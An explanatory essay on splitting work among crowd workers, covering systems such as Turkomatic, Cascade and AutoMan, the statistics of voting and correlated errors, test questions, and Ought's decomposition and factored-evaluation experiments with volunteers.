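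The test had only three tasks, too few to measure how much either change helped. A method that works half the time would complete all three in one run out of eight. Even if the crowd had completed all three tasks with supervision and none without it, chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in 20. Three tasks also can't represent the range of jobs that people might post. The failures are better evidence than the success rates, because one request for department chairs answered with furniture is enough to prove that context can disappear in this way. Measuring how often this happens would take a much larger experiment.

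### When researchers design the split

Researchers can instead work out the split once and reuse it for every job of the same kind. Chilton, Little and colleagues did this in 2013 with Cascade, which sorts a collection of items, such as 100 pieces of travel advice, into a tree of categories called a taxonomy. This job seems impossible to divide, since choosing useful categories appears to require one person to read everything.

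Their early versions failed in ways that resemble Turkomatic's. In one, workers took turns improving a shared taxonomy, which soon had so many categories that reading them took longer than most workers would spend. Workers also had trouble deciding whether to add categories, merge them or move items next. In another version, workers compared categories and disagreed widely. Some thought "air travel" meant the same as "flying", while others thought it was broader.

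A third version showed workers eight to ten items and asked for categories that fit at least two of them. Workers gave labels such as "good tips", which fit almost any travel advice and so don't help anyone find anything. They did better when they named a category for a single item, because they knew from experience that a label such as "TSA Security" would probably apply to other advice too.

In the final version, no worker sees the taxonomy at all, and each task can take as little as 20 seconds. Workers do three things:

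1. Suggest a category for each of eight items.
2. Choose the best of up to five suggested categories for one item.
3. Say which of seven categories fit one item.

A program then builds the tree from the answers by dropping categories with fewer than two items, merging categories whose items mostly overlap, and nesting related ones. "Air travel" and "flying" become one category if people put the same tips in both, so nobody has to decide what the words mean. Workers judge only individual items and don't need to see how the whole tree fits together.

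Chilton and colleagues also noticed that workers' answers depended on the other options on the screen. Workers tended to tick at least one category even when none fitted well. Cascade therefore asks twice. In the first round, a category needs only two of five votes to survive. In the second, workers see an item beside all its surviving categories, and a category needs four of five votes. Workers judge better in the second round because a weak category appears next to stronger ones. A similar correction could have helped Soylent's verifiers, who had to flag at least one rewrite in every set.

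On three collections, Cascade reached 80% to 90% of expert quality. It needed six times as much human labour but cost about the same because the crowd's time was cheaper. Chilton and colleagues say a run could take as little as five minutes because many people can work at once.

The extra labour is the overhead that CrowdForge's designers had warned about. With Cascade's standard settings, sorting the first 32 pieces of advice takes more than 1,400 tasks: roughly 20 to suggest categories, 160 to choose among them and about 1,260 to match every item with every category. A person who reads all 32 can skip most of those comparisons, because advice about packing obviously has nothing to do with restaurants. Workers who don't see the whole set must check each combination separately.

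Cascade works because every taxonomy job has the same structure, so it was worth the researchers' time to go through several failed versions to find a split that worked. A requester who wants one essay or one road trip can't spend months developing a plan for it. Turkomatic was meant for those requesters, and its plans have to come from workers who have barely begun to understand the job.

### Plans that nobody can change

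Better plans might not be enough, because people often discover what a job needs only by doing it. The issue is no longer limited to Mechanical Turk, since designers now adapt crowd workflows to chains of language-model calls, as Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues describe in *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023).

Fixed plans can work well with skilled people. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues assembled paid experts into teams for jobs such as design and engineering. The teams followed a sequence of linked tasks with planned handovers, and they needed half the working time of teams that managed themselves. These experts had larger tasks and more skill than Turkomatic's workers, so they could probably fill small gaps in a plan. The comparison also shows that planning together takes time, because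 a self-managed team has to spend hours discussing who does what. A ready-made plan removes much of that work.

Some of the same researchers later reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied 22 workers in six crowd teams using workflows to build websites. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often prevented them from changing the plan when the work didn't go as the planner had expected. Research on organisations suggests that all sufficiently complex work needs such changes. Retelny and colleagues therefore argue that complex work may be a basic limit on what fixed workflows can do, however carefully designed.

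Six teams doing one kind of work can't establish a limit on all workflows. The two findings are compatible, because a plan saves time as long as it's roughly right, and the loss appears when it's wrong. This matters for repairing a system like Turkomatic. Its plans are more flexible than CrowdForge's because workers write them during the job, but once voters have chosen a plan, the workers given its subtasks have few ways to object. In the outline above, a worker who finds that a subtask makes no sense can split it, guess or leave it for somebody else, but the planner doesn't learn from any of these choices that the step was wrong.

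A worker could instead send a subtask back with a reason, such as "this needs the first day's route", and the program could reopen the plan that created it. That would fix the missing route and perhaps the IKEA chairs, although the worker who listed furniture probably saw nothing to report. It would also make jobs longer and harder to price. Workers paid by the task might send back anything difficult, so somebody would have to decide which objections were fair. The requester can do this in the supervised version of Turkomatic, but the unsupervised version would have to ask other workers, who know no more about the job than the one who objected.

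## Redundant answers, votes and test questions

Asking other workers is still a common way to check crowd work because it is cheap and a program can do it without understanding the answers. How well it works depends on how often each worker is right and on whether the workers make different mistakes.

### How voting improves accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers, each worker picks the right one with probability *p*, and no worker's answer affects another's. When three workers vote, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly one is wrong. Any of the three could be the wrong one, so

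P(majority of three is right) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each worker is right 70% of the time, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. A panel of five can survive two mistakes. One mistake can fall on any of five workers, and two mistakes can fall on any of ten pairs:

P(majority of five is right) = *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

If each worker is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 83.7% of the time (0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309). Adding more workers brings smaller and smaller gains. Seven workers reach 87.4%, and it takes fifteen to reach 95%. Little and colleagues' rule in *TurKit*, which stops collecting votes as soon as one option has three, is exactly as accurate as a panel of five but needs only 3.9 votes on average.

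Extra votes improve the result only when workers are right more than half the time. Below that, they make it worse, which is why they didn't fix Turkomatic's plans.

### Mistakes that workers share

The formulas also assume that workers err independently. Correlated errors are mistakes that several workers share, for example because they all copied a wrong date from the same web page. Suppose that half the time all five workers give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that they answer independently the other half. The panel's accuracy is then

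0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 83.7% ≈ 77%

Five workers who share mistakes this often do slightly worse than three independent ones. Even a thousand could not get past 85% accuracy, because they would all give the same answer on half of the questions and be right on only 70% of those.

Workers don't have to copy from each other or from the same page for this to happen. Weld, Mausam and Dai, in *Human Intelligence Needs Artificial Intelligence*, point out that workers' errors are correlated because some questions are harder than others. They assume that workers err independently once the difficulty of the question is known. If *d* is the difficulty, from 0 to 1, and γ measures how error-prone a worker is, the worker's accuracy is

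½ × [1 + (1 − *d*)^γ]

The formula in the paper has a minus sign after the 1, presumably a misprint, since it would put every worker below 50%. On a question of difficulty 0.5, a worker with γ = 1 is right 75% of the time and one with γ = 2 is right 62.5% of the time, while on the hardest questions every worker is guessing.

The formula does not account for misleading questions. Its lowest value is 50%, but accuracy on a misleading question can be lower. Suppose workers are right 80% of the time on four questions out of five and 30% of the time on the fifth, which has a tempting wrong answer. Each worker is still right 70% of the time overall. A panel of five gets 94% of the ordinary questions right and 16% of the misleading ones, or about 79% in total. A very large panel would get all the ordinary questions right and all the misleading ones wrong.

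Voting removes slips and careless clicks because different workers make them on different questions. It does not correct a misreading that most workers share, and it can make a wrong answer look more certain than if one person had given it.

### Hiring until the answers agree

A fixed panel of five wastes money on easy questions and may be too small for hard ones. AutoMan, which Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues describe in *Automan*, sets the number of workers during the work. The programmer writes the question and sets the required confidence level, which is 95% by default. AutoMan then calculates how many workers must agree for their agreement to be unlikely to result from chance.

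If *n* workers choose at random among *k* options, the chance that they all choose the same one is *k* × (1/*k*)ⁿ. With two options and five workers it is 6.25%, which is too high for 95% confidence. With six workers it is 3.1%, so AutoMan starts by hiring six. A question with four options needs four workers. If workers can tick any combination of five boxes, there are 32 possible answers, and two workers who agree are enough.

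If the first workers all agree, the program returns their answer. Otherwise it estimates how many more votes it needs, hires that many workers and tests again. It requires stronger agreement in each round, because every extra test is another chance for workers to agree by luck. The winning answer does not need a majority, and on a four-option question 12 matching answers out of 25 are enough. A majority may also mean nothing, because three people guessing on a two-option question always produce one.

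When nobody accepts a task, AutoMan raises the pay and the time allowed. Barowy and colleagues limit the raise so that workers gain nothing by waiting for higher pay. If an open task has an 80% chance of still being there in the next round, the pay should rise by no more than 25%. Raising the pay might have helped the Turkomatic essay that stopped because nobody took the work, if low pay was the reason.

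The team ran the system twice on 72 very hard photographs of licence plates. It read 91.6% correctly, at about 12 cents a plate. In another test, 861 workers answered 71 questions that asked them to count objects in a picture. When asked for the number of "spoiled apples", workers split almost evenly between two answers because they disagreed about what counted as spoiled, so the program kept hiring workers until one answer was far enough ahead.

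Barowy and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, since the program did what they designed it to do. But the requester paid many workers to settle a question that only the requester could answer. A nearly even split is good evidence of unclear wording, so a program could stop at that point and ask the requester what they meant.

The opposite case, in which workers agree on a wrong answer, is more dangerous because it produces no warning. AutoMan's 95% confidence is only confidence that the agreement didn't come from random clicking. Barowy and colleagues argue that requesters shouldn't realistically expect anything worse than random answers, because workers gain nothing by choosing an answer they know is wrong. That is reasonable for deliberate errors, but workers who misread the instructions believe their wrong answer is right. If the first six all misread them the same way, the program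 stops and reports that answer with 95% confidence.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

A simple vote counts every worker equally, but the program could give reliable workers more weight if the requester knew who they were. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate reliability when nobody knows the right answers. They had in mind medical records, in which several clinicians record the same fact about a patient and sometimes disagree.

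Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Pattern of answers | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 |
| Ann disagrees with the other two | 18 |
| Ben disagrees with the other two | 24 |
| Cal disagrees with the other two | 24 |

A simplified version of the method works like this:

1. Treat the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Score each worker against those answers. Ann gets 82%, and Ben and Cal get 76% each.
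3. Use the scores to work out how likely each answer is to be right. A worker's weight is their score divided by their error rate, which is about 4.6 for Ann and 3.2 for each of the others. The weights of workers who agree are multiplied together. Ben and Cal therefore have a combined weight of about 10, and when they outvote Ann, the chance that she is right is 4.6 / (4.6 + 10), or 31%.
4. Score the workers again with partial credit. Ann now gets 0.31 of a point for each question on which the others outvoted her. Her score falls to 78%, and Ben's and Cal's fall to 70%.
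5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing.

The scores settle at 90% for Ann and 60% each for Ben and Cal. Ann's weight is then 9 and the combined weight of Ben and Cal is 2.25, so the program chooses Ann's answer even when they outvote her. If these scores are accurate, a simple majority vote would be right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90%.

The information comes from how often the workers agree with each other. Ann agrees with Ben and with Cal on 58 questions each, but Ben and Cal agree on only 52, slightly more than they would by guessing at random. The most likely explanation is that Ann usually knows the answer and the others often guess.

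Dawid and Skene's full method estimates each worker's error rate separately for each possible true answer. It can detect a worker who always says yes and correct for one who consistently mixes up two categories. Once the method has identified the pattern, a worker who reverses every answer is as useful as one who is always right.

All of this fails if workers share mistakes. Suppose Cal copies Ben. They agree on all 100 questions and outvote Ann on 42. The method scores Ben and Cal at 100% and Ann at 58%, so it adopts Ben's answers, of which 60% are correct. Workers who misunderstand a question in the same way cause the same problem without copying, because those who understood it look unreliable. The method also needs workers who answer many of the same questions, and most crowd workers do a few tasks and leave.

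Weld and colleagues considered a method of this kind, which also estimates each question's difficulty. They preferred to train their program on questions that experts had already answered, when those answers were not too expensive, because the program learns better from them.

### Test questions

Test questions, also called gold questions, check workers against known answers, which votes don't do. The requester mixes these questions into the work and judges each worker by their answers. The crowdsourcing market CrowdFlower did this routinely. According to Barowy and colleagues, it also had software that generated test questions, so requesters didn't have to write them all.

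Test questions cost less than votes. If one question in five is a test, the requester pays 25% more for each useful answer, while a panel of five costs five times as much as a single worker. But someone has to find the known answers, and a requester learns little about one worker from a few tests. If workers must get at least eight of ten test questions right, someone guessing on two-way questions passes about 5% of the time, a worker who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time, and one who is right 70% of the time passes 38% of the time. The result for mediocre workers therefore depends largely on chance. Workers who do only four tasks never reach the tenth test question.

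Workers can learn to recognise the tests. An ordinary item usually reaches a worker only once, but test questions come from a limited pool and repeat. If each page contains one test drawn at random from a pool of 50, more than half of workers will have seen a repeat by their ninth page. Tests also tend to have unusually clear answers, like the sailboat caption on the photograph of a woman in a white dress. A worker who spots the tests can answer them carefully and rush through the rest. Requesters can't easily tell how often this happens, because they see only the worker's good score. Generating many new tests makes them harder to recognise, provided they resemble the real work.

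Unlike a vote, a test question can reveal a misunderstanding that everyone shares. If most workers give the same wrong answer to one, the instructions are probably at fault, and the requester finds out before paying for the rest of the job. Test questions only reveal misunderstandings the requester has thought of. A requester who never imagined that the price of an iPhone could be in rupees won't write a test question about currencies. A test on one subtask also can't show that the job needed a different set of subtasks.

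### Workers who know each other

In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues tested the assumption that workers work independently. They drew on 118 interviews in India, 1,364 survey responses and a small task on Mechanical Turk that nearly 5,000 people completed. Workers helped each other open accounts and told each other about good tasks, and some did the work together. One married couple divided tasks between them, with the wife taking those that depended on language and the husband those that depended on design. One woman's sons helped her sort search terms.

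Account rental undermines the safeguards that programs rely on, because one person can rent two accounts and vote twice. Barowy and colleagues argue that one person can't easily hold several accounts, because Amazon requires unique financial details. But one student in Kerala had been working through a stranger's account in exchange for 20% of his earnings.

Workers helping each other understand instructions is a bigger problem for voting. Roughly 5% of workers on four platforms usually asked on a forum or blog when they did not understand a task, and another 5% asked a friend or relative who did the same kind of work. Requesters most need independent answers on these tasks, because a split vote would reveal the ambiguity, while a guess that spreads through a forum makes the vote look unanimous.

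A later study by some of the same researchers measured how many workers knew each other. Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, paid 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to choose a nickname, swap nicknames with workers they knew and record the links. Only 1,389 workers (13.4%) had any link, and half of those had two or fewer. The researchers think their sample included most workers active at the time.

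They recorded 5,268 links among about 54 million possible pairs. If a requester drew five workers at random, only about one panel in a thousand would contain a linked pair. The true figure must be higher, partly because workers may not have reported every contact. Panels are also far from random. In Gray and colleagues' small task, 41% of workers arrived through an online forum, and 55% did on the busiest days. Workers who reach a task through the same forum post within an hour of each other may end up on the same panel.

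Little may have seen this happen in an experiment where workers invented company names. He discarded 14 duplicates, 13 of them from the last three workers on a single company. He suspected that a group had misunderstood the directions together or was trying to cheat, but he had not recorded the internet addresses that might have settled the question.

Copying is probably a minor source of correlated errors in most small tasks, because asking a friend takes longer than answering a two-cent question. Strangers who read the same vague instruction or lack the same fact will make the same mistake, and barring workers from collaborating would not prevent this.

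### Improving one answer or choosing among several

Requesters sometimes deliberately give up independence by showing each worker what earlier workers produced. In his thesis, Little compared this iterative method with a parallel one, in which workers answer alone and the best answer is chosen by vote. One of his three comparisons used blurred text.

In another experiment, workers described 30 photographs. In the iterative version, six workers took turns editing a description. After each turn, five voters compared the new version with the best one so far, and the winner went to the next writer. In the parallel version, six workers each wrote a description from scratch, and voters chose the best through the same series of comparisons. Either way, a description cost 37 cents, including 25 cents for voting. Other workers then rated the results from 1 to 10.

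The iterative descriptions had an average rating of 7.9 and the parallel ones 7.4, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Iterative descriptions were also longer (336 characters against 241), and length explained the whole difference in ratings. Workers spent about two and a half minutes on each task in both versions, so the advantage of taking turns was that short efforts added up. A parallel worker paid more to write more might have done as well, but Little didn't test this.

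For the company names, six workers each suggested five names for a made-up business. Workers in the iterative version could see all the earlier suggestions, while those in the parallel version worked alone. The iterative names had an average rating of 6.4, against 6.2 for the parallel ones, and names from the last worker in each sequence averaged 6.7. But the parallel version produced the highest-rated name for four of the six companies. Its ratings were more spread out, so it had more very good names and more bad ones.

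Seeing earlier work gave workers a decent idea to copy and discouraged them from looking for a different one. When the task was to name an online chat service, the first worker in the sequence used "chat" in all five suggestions, and so did the next two. The corresponding workers in the parallel version used the word in three of fifteen names.

Six companies are too few to be sure of this, since a coin tossed six times lands heads at least four times about a third of the time. Still, it fits the blurred-text experiment, in which workers left a plausible early misreading in place. One worker complained that "it's hard to see anything else but the words already there". That experiment had no vote between turns. In the photograph experiment, a worse version had to win three of five votes before anyone built on it. Votes between turns probably stop careless edits, but they are less likely to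 stop a sensible misreading, because voters find it plausible for the same reason the next worker does.

A requester should therefore probably have workers take turns if an acceptable answer is enough, and collect several independent answers if an excellent one is needed and there is a reliable way to recognise the best. Recognising the best answer is difficult, as Soylent's Verify stage showed. Merging, which CrowdForge used on its outlines, depends less on a single choice because it keeps material from several answers.

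### Choosing the next step

A program can decide after each answer whether another one is worth its price, instead of fixing the number of turns and votes in advance. TurKontrol, an earlier system by some of the researchers behind *Human Intelligence Needs Artificial Intelligence*, did this for iterative writing. After each turn, it estimated the quality of the old and new versions, then chose whether to buy another vote, buy another improvement or stop.

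For example, suppose the requester would pay 20 cents to get the better of two descriptions instead of the worse, and a vote costs one cent. Voters are right 70% of the time, and the program estimates a 60% chance that the new description is better. Keeping the new description without a vote would be right 60% of the time, while buying one vote and following it would be right 70% of the time. The extra ten percentage points are worth two cents, so the vote is worth buying. If the estimate were already 90%, a single vote against the new description would not change the choice, so buying just one would waste a cent.

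In early experiments, TurKontrol cost up to 28% less than earlier methods for the same quality. Weld and colleagues wanted its successor, Clowder, to apply the same approach to many kinds of workflow, including Find-Fix-Verify. For each job, Clowder would choose a workflow from a library, set the price, test different page designs and keep a running estimate of each worker's skill. They had only started building Clowder when they described it, so the 28% figure applies only to TurKontrol.

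Zhang, Horvitz and Parkes (2013), in *Automated Workflow Synthesis*, also tested how best to spread votes across a job. Workers sorted grey tiles from light to dark using quicksort, which compares every other item with a chosen one, splits them into two piles and repeats the process on each pile. Early comparisons involve very different shades, while later ones involve similar shades that are easier to confuse. Their program learned how often workers made each kind of mistake, simulated many ways of assigning voters, and kept the one that gave the best result within the budget. The chosen workflows made 13% fewer errors than the baselines for the same amount of work.

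This is a more exact version of Little's advice to add redundancy only where a job needs it. It requires the correct order of the tiles, or at least a good model of workers' mistakes, and few requesters have either for an essay. The improvement is also modest, even though the job suits the method well.

These systems can improve only the plans that people give them. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of voters inside a sorting method that computer scientists had already worked out, and Clowder's library would contain workflows that people had written. Clowder would also adjust how finely it divides a job, for example by trying audio clips of different lengths, because workers lack context in short clips and lose attention during long ones. That could fix pieces that are the wrong size, but it would not help with steps that depend on each other, like the days of Turkomatic's road trip.

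## Ought's decomposition experiments with willing participants

Extra votes can't fix a plan whose steps depend on each other, but people who care about the result might notice the problem and work around it. Turkomatic's designers tried expert workers on only three tasks, too few to draw conclusions from. Ought ran larger experiments in 2018 and 2019. Many of its participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and similar organisations. According to Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, participants in its early experiments already knew the research background, including the problem the method was meant to solve.

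Laziness explains fewer of the failures among willing participants, but they could still rush, misread a question, lack a fact they needed, or split a task badly.

### Mosaic

Mosaic was Ought's web app for answering a question by splitting it into a tree of smaller ones. Each participant saw one workspace at a time, which contained a single question and any information that came with it. The participant could answer the question or ask subquestions, each of which became a new workspace. For example, if the main question is why the narrator of a story dislikes her uncle, one participant might ask which paragraphs mention the uncle and what he does in each. The participants who answer those subquestions may never learn what their answers are for.

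By mid-2018, Ought had tried decomposition only informally, with one person doing the whole breakdown. That person remembers everything from one workspace to the next, so this kind of trial can't show how much harder the job gets when nobody sees the whole. Ought planned to have a manager assign tasks to about five people, but the manager's job was harder than expected, so Ought wrote a scheduling program instead. The program kept two people off the same workspace and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them.

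In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, about one a week, with 7 to 10 participants each. All but one session used reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and all but the last had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace. The sessions took about 50 person-hours in total, including time spent discussing strategy.

Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic. Ought doesn't say whether that is elapsed time or working time added up across participants. If it is working time, splitting the questions multiplied the work by about 12. If it is elapsed time, the increase was larger still, because several people were working at once. Cheng and colleagues' receipt task also took longer in pieces, but less than twice as long, and one person did all the pieces. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is loose,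 but it suggests that much of the extra time in Mosaic came from passing work between people. Each participant had to work out what the question meant and then write an answer that made sense to somebody who had not seen the same page.

Because the sessions lasted only an hour, the groups solved just a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of them with more time.

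### From time limits to character limits

The 90-second limit stopped anyone from solving the whole question alone, as intended, but Ought concluded that it also made people frantic, which probably made the questions harder than necessary. Factored cognition is a claim about people who see little of a problem, not about people in a rush. Rushed volunteers make the same sort of slips as crowd workers hurrying to earn more per hour.

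Ought therefore became more hopeful about limiting how much people could read and write. A workspace might allow at most 400 characters of input and 400 of output, or roughly 70 words each, and the participant could think for as long as necessary. This tests the idea more directly, but a character limit alone doesn't keep contributions small, since one person could spend an hour on a single workspace.

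Because the trees were so large, Ought added participants it called oracles, who had full background information and no limits. They answered the subquestions that clearly could be split further, so that everyone else could spend their time on the doubtful ones. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on someone correctly judging which subquestions are safe to skip. If a branch that looked easy would have failed, the oracle's answer hides the failure.

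Participants also needed shared habits. They were unsure, for example, whether to use all the time allotted to their part of the tree or hand some back. Turkomatic's workers had been confused about how much work to give the next person, and these researchers had a similar difficulty even though they met every week and discussed strategy. They wrote down proposed rules but, as of the end of 2018, did not follow them consistently.

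Ought called these experiments exploratory and intended them more to improve its methods than to test factored cognition. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably, but suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

### Relay

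Relay, which Ben Goldhaber built and ran for Ought from September to November 2018, had players take turns on a problem instead of working in a tree of questions as in Mosaic. The first player got a programming puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Every ten minutes a new player took over the notes and the code, until somebody had the right answer. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically, and required some mathematics as well as working code. One example is to find how many different sums of two or more positive whole numbers make one hundred.

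In its report at the end of 2018, Ought counted 98 users, who made 281 attempts at 40 problems in 47 hours of work and solved four. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (July 2020), Goldhaber and Evans give 103 volunteers and 48 hours, and do not explain the differences.

Players solved only four of 40 problems, which may partly reflect how little time each problem received. Problems got an average of seven ten-minute turns, or 70 minutes, and Goldhaber and Evans say that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle alone. The average problem therefore received about as much time as one person might have needed, so time lost in handovers could leave it unfinished. Only 25 of the problems had at least five attempts. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less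 efficient on these puzzles.

Ought also had its own reasons not to blame every failure on decomposition. Players varied widely in skill, and some could not have solved the puzzles even alone, so a relay may have failed only because few of its players knew the mathematics. Players also tried to make as much progress as possible in their ten minutes, though the group would have done better if they had tidied up the work for the next person. They usually needed several attempts to learn this, but most played only a few times, so the results mainly describe beginners.

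Bugs were another problem, because players could not be confident that the strangers before them had left working code. This is a weaker excuse than the others, because mistakes will be passed on in any workflow where people build on strangers' work, and practice may only reduce them.

The longest chain shows how much damage one mistake can do. Forty-one players worked on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made substantial progress in nearly seven hours, but a one-line bug stayed in the code until the end. The program tracked which digits a number had used, and the faulty line recorded the first digit as unused. The bug was not obvious from the code alone, so a player had to understand both the puzzle and the code to find it, and Goldhaber and Evans think that ten minutes each was too short for that.

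After 13 attempts, another relay produced an answer that was off by a hundred-millionth, so the puzzle still counted as unsolved. In a job where nearly right is good enough, that answer would have been a success. The players on "Prize Strings" built on each other's work and solved the puzzle after three attempts.

### What players could pass on

In a comment on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, one player said that some problems came with ten pages of notes on everything earlier players had tried and no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when the notes included a specific task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which anyone who can program could do without understanding the puzzle.

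A little arithmetic shows why the length of a turn matters so much. If each turn lasts *T* minutes and a player needs *c* minutes to catch up, only *T* − *c* minutes go into new work, so the relay takes longer than one uninterrupted person by a factor of

*T* / (*T* − *c*)

If catching up takes eight minutes, a relay with ten-minute turns takes five times as long as one person working alone, while a relay with 30-minute turns takes about 1.4 times as long. If catching up takes ten minutes, ten-minute turns produce nothing. Catch-up time also tends to rise as the notes get longer, unless somebody spends a turn shortening them.

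Players worked out some remedies. They marked which notes were out of date, listed tasks that were ready to start, wrote tests for finished parts of the code and spent turns rewriting the notes. But explaining more in a handover doesn't always help. Goldhaber and Evans cite an experiment in which people improved a tool one after another. Passing on theories of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because it stopped them from trying things. Little's blurred-text readers similarly struggled to see past an earlier guess.

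Relay was also a weaker test of factored cognition than Mosaic, because players could see the original puzzle and everything earlier players had written, and were limited more by time than by information. Goldhaber later told a reader that he did not think he could conclude much about the larger question. He could not tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software had caused the trouble.

### Judging answers instead of producing them

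In March 2019, Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers from small pieces and had them judge finished answers instead, which it calls factored evaluation. If an expert or a program can already produce a good answer, rebuilding it from pieces wastes effort. Checking is also often easier than solving, as with a completed Sudoku. Ought had also found that producing anything interesting took enormous decomposition trees.

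Soylent's results were mixed on this point, but its verifiers did well when they had to pick the best of several corrections. Ought gave its judges that kind of choice.

Ought's judge had to answer a question about a text, such as what a music reviewer thinks of an album, while reading at most 650 characters of it, or a little over 100 words. Two experts, who could read the whole text, each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other was malicious and tried to make the judge accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions before choosing. The experts could argue as they liked, but they could not lie about quotations or where in the text these came from.

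Both experts answered each follow-up question, and a different judge then used the same method to decide which expert was honest. The process stopped only when judges chose an answer without asking anything. If every judge asked all six questions for three levels, one music review would require 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 decisions.

Real trees were smaller but still became unmanageable. One ran for more than two months without reaching a decision. It had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 participants. Each question needed at least three assignments, one for each expert and one for the judge, and averaged about four and a half. Ought responded with a rule called Most Interesting Branch, under which the two experts agreed on a single path through the tree to explore and yielded to each other on everything else. In the example above, this would cut 259 decisions to four. The rule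 relies on the honest expert to find where the malicious answer fails.

Ought found that even skilled and well-trained participants sometimes misread a question or the text and chose the wrong answer. This is good evidence that hurry and bad faith are not the only causes of misreading. Ought planned to have several people vote on each subtask, so that one person's mistake would not let the malicious expert win.

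Voting should help with slips, but it is less clear that it helps against a malicious expert, who can look for wording that most judges will misunderstand. An ordinary misleading question can also lead many judges to make the same error, but the expert would cause it deliberately.

Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge if it set rules, gave feedback and let people play. Participants found tactics, but many were specific to these rules and these music reviews. By mid-2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, and it decided to have its own staff design strategies and test them on single-layer trees. One suggestion from the game was to have experts write a complete argument for each answer at the start, which judges could then check piece by piece.

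### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested a version of that suggestion in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. An example is "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The employee then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using smaller claims and quotations from the review. Someone else who had read the review chose quotations that undermined each step.

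Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Some judges saw a smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the smaller claims and estimated how likely the main claim would be if they were all true. If any step looked weak, the argument failed and the program classed the main claim as false.

Ought built 51 arguments and collected 2,722 judgments, with at least four people judging each step in 49 of the arguments. It compared three versions, in which judges saw the claim alone, the claim with quotations, or one step of the full argument. Ought ranked the judges of each step from most sceptical to most trusting, and the step passed if the judge at a chosen rank was confident enough. It chose the rank and the confidence threshold separately for each version after seeing the data, aiming to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more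 than 80% of the accepted claims true.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The method using full arguments did better and accepted only one false claim, but it rejected most claims, including 14 of the 24 true ones.

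The first row suggests that the choice of settings can inflate the results. Judges who saw only the claim knew nothing about the film, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. With well-chosen settings, their guesses still reached 55%, and both of the claims they accepted were true. Some of the 69% probably comes from choosing the settings in the same way. Ought acknowledges that the gap between the full arguments and plain quotations is too small to mean anything, so the study does not show that splitting the argument further helped.

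### A veto instead of a vote

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, even though they all saw the same few lines. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. A majority vote would therefore have passed many bad steps.

The best setting for the full arguments used the 1st percentile of the judgments, which is practically the lowest, so a step failed if any of its seven or eight judges thought it less than about 23% likely. Accuracy was 59% with the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%, and 55% with the median and a pass mark of 75%.

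The veto catches more bad steps because one person who notices missing evidence knows something that the rest don't. It also makes the method fragile. Each full argument had about 32 judgments on average. If a judge has just a 2.7% chance of giving a sound step a very low number, then

1 − 0.973³² ≈ 58%

of sound arguments will fail, which is the share that did. With twice as many judges the figure would be about 83%. Deeper arguments would have the same problem, since every extra step gives somebody else a chance to object, and Ought hoped eventually to use much deeper ones.

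The question may also have been harder than it looked. These judges had to decide whether a single step was acceptable, as Soylent's verifiers did, while the 2019 judges chose between two answers. Ought thought the instructions were not clear enough and suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

### Why careful judges were wrong

Ought examined each mistake made under the rule that gave 59% accuracy. It counted nine false claims that passed and 12 true claims that failed. The reported accuracy implies eight false claims passed, so one of the figures is slightly off. Careless judging can't explain most of the errors.

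In one case the false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but nobody could show that in a quotation of 200 characters. In Ought's notation, *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the whole review:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

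The claim is likely given the quotation but very unlikely given the full review. A judge who sees only the quotation and answers "probably true" has reasoned correctly but is wrong, and more judges shown only the quotation would give the same wrong answer.

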